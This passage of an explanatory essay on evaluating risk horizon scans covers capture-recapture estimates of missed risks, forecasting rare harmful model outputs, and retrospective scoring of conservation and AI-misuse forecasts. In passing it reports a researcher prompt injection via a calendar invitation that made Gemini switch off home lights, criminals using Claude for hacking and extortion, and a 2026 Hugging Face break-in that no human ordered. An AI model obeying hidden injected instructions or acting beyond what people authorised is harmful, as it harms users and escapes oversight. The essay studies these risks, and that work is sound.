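The calculation requires the teams to be independent, and they rarely are. Teams that use the same sources tend to find the same risks, which makes their combined list look more complete than it is. If both read the same newspapers and started from the same repository, they might have 24 risks in common. The estimated total would be 50, with 46 found and only 4 missed.

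Teams that are too different cause the opposite error. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, note that different methods can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem. In the shopping agent example, the guidewords find malfunctions and the futures wheel finds the effects of success, so a small overlap was to be expected. The guidewords produced three candidate risks and the wheel four, with only the empty shelves in common. This gives an estimated total of 12, which suggests that half are missing, but the estimate is probably too high because the methods differ so much.

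Someone also has to decide when two descriptions refer to the same risk. "Agents ignore recalls" and "families miss safety notices" could be one risk or two. If a stricter reader rejects four of the 12 matches, the estimated total rises from 100 to 150 and the estimated number missed from 42 to 88. Good–Turing estimates also depend on how risks are grouped.

The set of risks must also stay the same between the two searches. If the second team starts after an update that lets assistants place orders, some of the risks it finds did not exist when the first team searched. The formula would count them as risks the first team missed.

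The estimate leaves out risks that neither team could find, such as one where the only people harmed so far write in a language neither team reads. When the teams resemble each other, 42 is therefore best treated as a minimum. It is still more useful than no estimate, particularly if the teams also publish the totals they get from strict and lenient matching.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

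Testers can also miss a known behaviour because it is rare. The pharmacy's assistant might answer a thousand test questions safely and still recommend a dangerous dose somewhere in its first million conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from a small test.

Their method relies on the fact that a question which usually gets a safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the question's elicitation probability. Instead of counting harmful answers, they measure the elicitation probability of every question in the test and look at how the highest values grow as the number of questions increases. If p is roughly the highest probability to expect among n questions, then for large n

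−log p = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that depend on the model and the behaviour. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −log p by the same factor.

Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a one in a million chance (10^−6) of producing a dangerous dose, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 questions and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would produce a dangerous dose about one time in 60, although the testers had probably never seen it happen. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test, and for most of their experiments they calculated the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model, without waiting for it to appear.

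The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

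Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single question is especially dangerous. If a million questions each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is ten.

The forecasts apply only if real users ask the same sorts of questions as the testers did. People who want to misuse a model will change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for it. The experiments also forecast behavior for at most a thousand times as many questions as were tested, whereas a developer who tests 1,000 questions and then serves a billion needs a forecast for a million times as many. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend that far but lacked the resources to check. They suggest running it continuously on live conversations, which would reduce the problem of users' questions changing over time.

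Somebody also has to name a behaviour before anyone can measure its probability. After Østergaard's 2023 editorial, a developer could have used this method to estimate how often its chatbot would endorse a delusion, but the method could not have identified that behaviour in the first place.

### What became of 15 conservation issues

The annual conservation scan began after conservationists missed an important issue. In *Conservation issues on the horizon*, Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) recall that President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels in 2006, and that the European Union soon took similar measures. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland thought they might have foreseen the issue if they had been looking, and the first scan followed in 2009.

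*Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed what had happened to the 15 issues on that first list. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

The success rate is 73% if moderate effects count and 33% if only widespread effects do. With only 15 issues, the 95% confidence interval for the 73% figure is roughly 45% to 92%. Sutherland and Ockendon's own summary, that almost all the issues had grown in importance, is somewhat generous.

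The reviewers based their judgements on scientific literature and news coverage. They also asked how many of 12 conservation organisations were working on each issue. That proportion had risen for nine issues and fallen for six, so much of the list had not attracted lasting attention from its intended readers.

Eight of the nine reviewers co-wrote the original scan, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*. They knew best what its brief descriptions meant, but they were assessing their own work. Outside reviewers might have been stricter about what counts as a moderate effect.

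A comparison group would help more. Research on most subjects grows over ten years, so some of the 15 issues would have gained attention even if the panel had picked them at random. The natural comparison is with the issues the panel considered and dropped. If those gained as much attention, the scoring and discussion did not improve the choice.

The review can't show what the scan missed, because the reviewers looked only at issues on the list. To find misses, someone who had never seen the list would have to write down the conservation issues that became important by 2019, and then check how many the scan had included. A list of 15 was bound to leave many out, and the British Ecological Society's *Horizon Scanning Reveals Issues of Conservation Concern for 2010* noted at the time that it was not meant to be exhaustive. The test would be whether the issues the scan left out mattered less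 than the ones it included.

The scan's organisers now review some of their old issues every year. In the 2026 edition, Sutherland and colleagues discuss six issues from the 2016 scan, and two of these show how hard scoring can be. One was artificial superintelligence, which they describe as having developed rapidly. But their evidence shows advances in ordinary AI, such as software that identifies species, which most people would not call superintelligence.

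The other was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents it for at least 16 years. The harm did not occur, probably because governments acted, so counting this issue as a false alarm would be unfair. Sutherland and colleagues say that nobody can determine whether a scan affected what happened to an issue, so the scan can't be credited with the agreement either.

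Health services are better placed to measure misses because they can compare a scan with an outside list, the technologies that reached assessment. Any technology on that list that never appeared in the scan is a miss. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* follows topics filtered between 2017 and 2021 that an English scanning centre submitted to the national body that assesses treatments. In *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025) set out to check the accuracy of a Spanish scan over eight years, using full assessment reports as well as the scan's own files.

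Published success rates for other scans are also fairly high. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites a review that found a long-term Delphi study of the health sector accurate on 14 of 18 issues. This result has the same main weakness as the conservation review, because it covers only the issues that were listed and does not measure how many were missed.

### Checking a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

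Two well-known exercises on AI are now old enough to check provisionally against later events. The first, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018), grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. Its 26 authors came from universities, companies and campaigning groups, and included Dario Amodei, who went on to head Anthropic, and Owain Evans, whose team later discovered emergent misalignment.

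The group divided threats into digital, physical and political. It asked how AI might expand existing threats, create new ones or change the character of threats, and it considered technology already available or plausible within five years. It illustrated the threats with short scenarios but gave no probabilities, so a scorer can check whether something similar has happened but can't tell whether the group was too confident.

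| Area | Leading concern | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | AI automates hacking and targeted phishing | Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with little human involvement and a few successes | Happened, but after more than five years |
| Physical | Attackers use drones and robots that need less human control | Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025 with over 100 small drones, which people piloted remotely with some help from software | Partly happened, mostly in wars |
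| Political | Fake video and targeted propaganda | A fake video claimed that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from Ireland's 2025 presidential election | Happened, with less effect than many feared |

The digital evidence calls for some caution because it comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used, and outside security researchers complained that the company had published too little for them to verify it. Even so, the forecast got the direction right in all three areas. The group was weakest on timing, which matters to anyone deciding when to spend money on defences.

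### Checking a 2020 ranking of AI-enabled crimes

The second exercise came from University College London (UCL). In *AI-enabled future crime*, Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020) collected examples of possible crimes from research papers, news and fiction, and grouped them by type. They then brought together 31 people from universities, business, the police and government for two days to rank the crimes, considering how much harm each could do, how much criminals could gain, how easy it would be and how hard it would be to stop. The ranking covered 20 uses of AI over the next 15 years, according to UCL's press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat*.

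ZDNet's *Evil AI* lists the six crimes that the participants ranked as being of high concern. The table compares them with later evidence.

| Crime | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Fake audio and video | FBI records describe criminals imitating senior officials' voices since April 2025 | Happened |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | The man who killed 14 people with a truck in New Orleans in January 2025 drove it himself | No well-known case |
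| Tailored phishing | Reuters tested phishing emails written by chatbots on 108 older volunteers in 2025, and about 11% clicked on a link | Happened, but nobody knows how much phishing relies on AI |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation in 2025 and made Google's Gemini switch off the lights in a home | Demonstrated by researchers |
| Large-scale blackmail | Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and write the ransom demands | Begun, on a modest scale |
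| AI-written fake news | NewsGuard, which rates news sites, had counted more than 1,200 unreliable sites with AI-generated content by May 2025 | Happened |

Three of the six have clearly happened, two are at an early stage and one has not visibly happened. The 15 years run until about 2035, so it is too early to call driverless vehicles a false alarm.

The ranking was less of an early warning than its record suggests. In 2019, the year before the ranking came out, fraudsters reportedly imitated a chief executive's voice to steal about €220,000 from a British energy company. People had been writing about AI-generated fake news since at least the release of GPT-2. The participants were right to take these crimes seriously, but they mostly ranked threats that specialists already knew about.

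### What the two exercises left out

The most important omission is probably fake sexual images of real people. Face-swapped pornography had been spreading online since late 2017, and in 2019 the company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it had found were pornographic and made without consent. Yet both exercises focused more on fraud, blackmail and politics, and neither made this a leading threat of its own. The sexually explicit Grok images on X show that the problem has continued.

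The UCL criteria may have contributed to this, because one of the four was criminal profit and many people who make such images aren't trying to earn money. The harm also falls mainly on women and girls, who may have had little say in a workshop on security. A different panel using the same method could have reached a different order.

Other omissions follow from the scope of the two exercises. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out indirect effects, such as mass unemployment, and harms that arise when people without malicious aims interact. The UCL exercise was about crime. So neither could have included chatbot-related delusions, or the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which no human attacker ordered. A fair score would count these separately from misses, but a government that had used the two lists as its guide to AI risk would still have had no warning of them.

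Scoring after the event is also open to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning of it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. They generally rated that ending as more likely than did people who were told no ending, even when it was false.

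"Disrupting AI-controlled systems" shows how the bias could affect a scan's score. Someone who knows about the calendar invitation may decide it is exactly what the participants meant, though a scorer in 2020 might have required a blackout or a train crash. Organisers can avoid this by writing the scoring rule before the outcome is known. It is too late to do that for old scans, but organisers can mix the listed issues with rejected ones and ask judges who have never seen the list to rate them all.

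### How to measure lead time

A correct warning is of little use if everyone already knows about the risk. Lead time is the time between the first documented warning of a risk and its wide recognition. The table gives rough lead times for five AI risks.

| Risk | Early warning | Sign of wide recognition | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions linked to chatbots | Østergaard's editorial, August 2023 | Press reports, May 2025 | 21 months |
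| Multi-agent risk | Hammond and colleagues, February 2025 | Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | 17 months |
| Emergent misalignment | Truthful AI's paper, February 2025 | Publication in *Nature*, January 2026 | 11 months |
| Prompt injection | Willison's name for it, September 2022 | Warning from Britain's NCSC, 2023 | About a year |
| Gradual disempowerment | Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025 | None that is clear yet | Unknown |

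Each figure depends on which dates are used. If inclusion in the MIT taxonomy counts as recognition, the lead time for multi-agent risk drops from 17 months to two. Engineers knew about prompt injection within days, so for them the lead time was almost zero.

The starting date is even easier to move. In 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that brief contact with ELIZA, his simple 1960s chatbot, could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Counted from his book, the lead time for chatbot-related delusions is 49 years. But before the 2025 cases, hardly anyone would have searched a 1976 book for that sentence. An early warning should count only if it described the mechanism well enough for someone to act on it at the time.

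Choosing only famous successes inflates the average lead time further. Suppose ten risks became serious and a scan flagged eight of them, with lead times of 6, 5, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 years. The two misses count as zero.

| Risks included | Average lead time |
|---|---|
| The three best-known successes | 5 years |
| All eight flagged risks | 2.5 years |
| All ten serious risks | 2 years |

The median lead time for all ten cases is only one year. Someone who had heard only about the three best-known cases would expect five years to prepare, and would usually get far less. False alarms don't appear in the table because they have no date of recognition, so a team that flagged everything could report an excellent lead time. The team should publish the number of false alarms next to the average.

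Leaving out unresolved warnings can bias the average in the other direction. If gradual disempowerment becomes widely recognised in 2040, its lead time will be 15 years, but an average calculated today can't include it. Teams should list such warnings as open, with their age so far.

Lead time should also be compared with how long a response takes. The 21 months between Østergaard's editorial and the first wave of press reports would have been slightly too short for the slowest of the US federal measures that Hung and colleagues examined, but a developer could have changed its tests within weeks.

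### What to record now

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to repair. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* points out that horizon scanning has no standard guidance on reporting, particularly on how scanners identify, select and prioritise what they find. Until there is a standard, a team can keep a short record for each candidate, such as the worry that people who leave shopping to an AI agent will lose track of prices.

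| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Date, and edition of the starting list | 1 December 2026, current MIT taxonomy |
| Source | A futures wheel, with no reports from shoppers yet |
| Prediction that could fail | By the end of 2029, households with agents pay at least 5% more for the same groceries than similar households without them |
| Probability | 20% |
| Conditions | At least a quarter of households use agents |
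| Decision and reasons | Investigate, because the remedy gets harder once shops close their public websites |
| Warnings and responses | Whom the team told, when, and what they did |
| Scoring | A consumer group that took no part in the scan, in January 2030 |

The probability lets a scorer reward honest uncertainty. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If a team gives ten candidates a 20% chance each and two of them happen, its score is 0.16:

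(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16

A team that said 50% every time would score 0.25. The first team does better even though most of its candidates did not materialize. If a prediction's conditions are never met, the scorer should leave it out rather than count it as a failure.

The team should keep the same record for the candidates it rejects, because they are the comparison group that the conservation review lacked. It should also save the final list exactly as published, because calculating a success rate requires a fixed total. UCL's release counts 20 AI-enabled crimes, while Vice's *Experts Ranked AI-Enabled Future Crimes, From the Most Threatening to the Least* says the group compared 18. To measure misses, the team can choose an outside list in advance, such as next year's additions to an incident database, and commit to checking how many of its entries the scan had flagged.

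Recording the source of each candidate also lets organisers compare people with AI models as scanners. While preparing the workshop for the 2026 conservation scan, the organisers discovered that participants had used generative AI to prepare two of the 35 issues up for discussion. The panel gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15. This is weak evidence against the models, because two issues picked at random would both have failed about a third of the time (20/35 × 19/34). A few more years of records like this would show whether the models' suggestions are any good.
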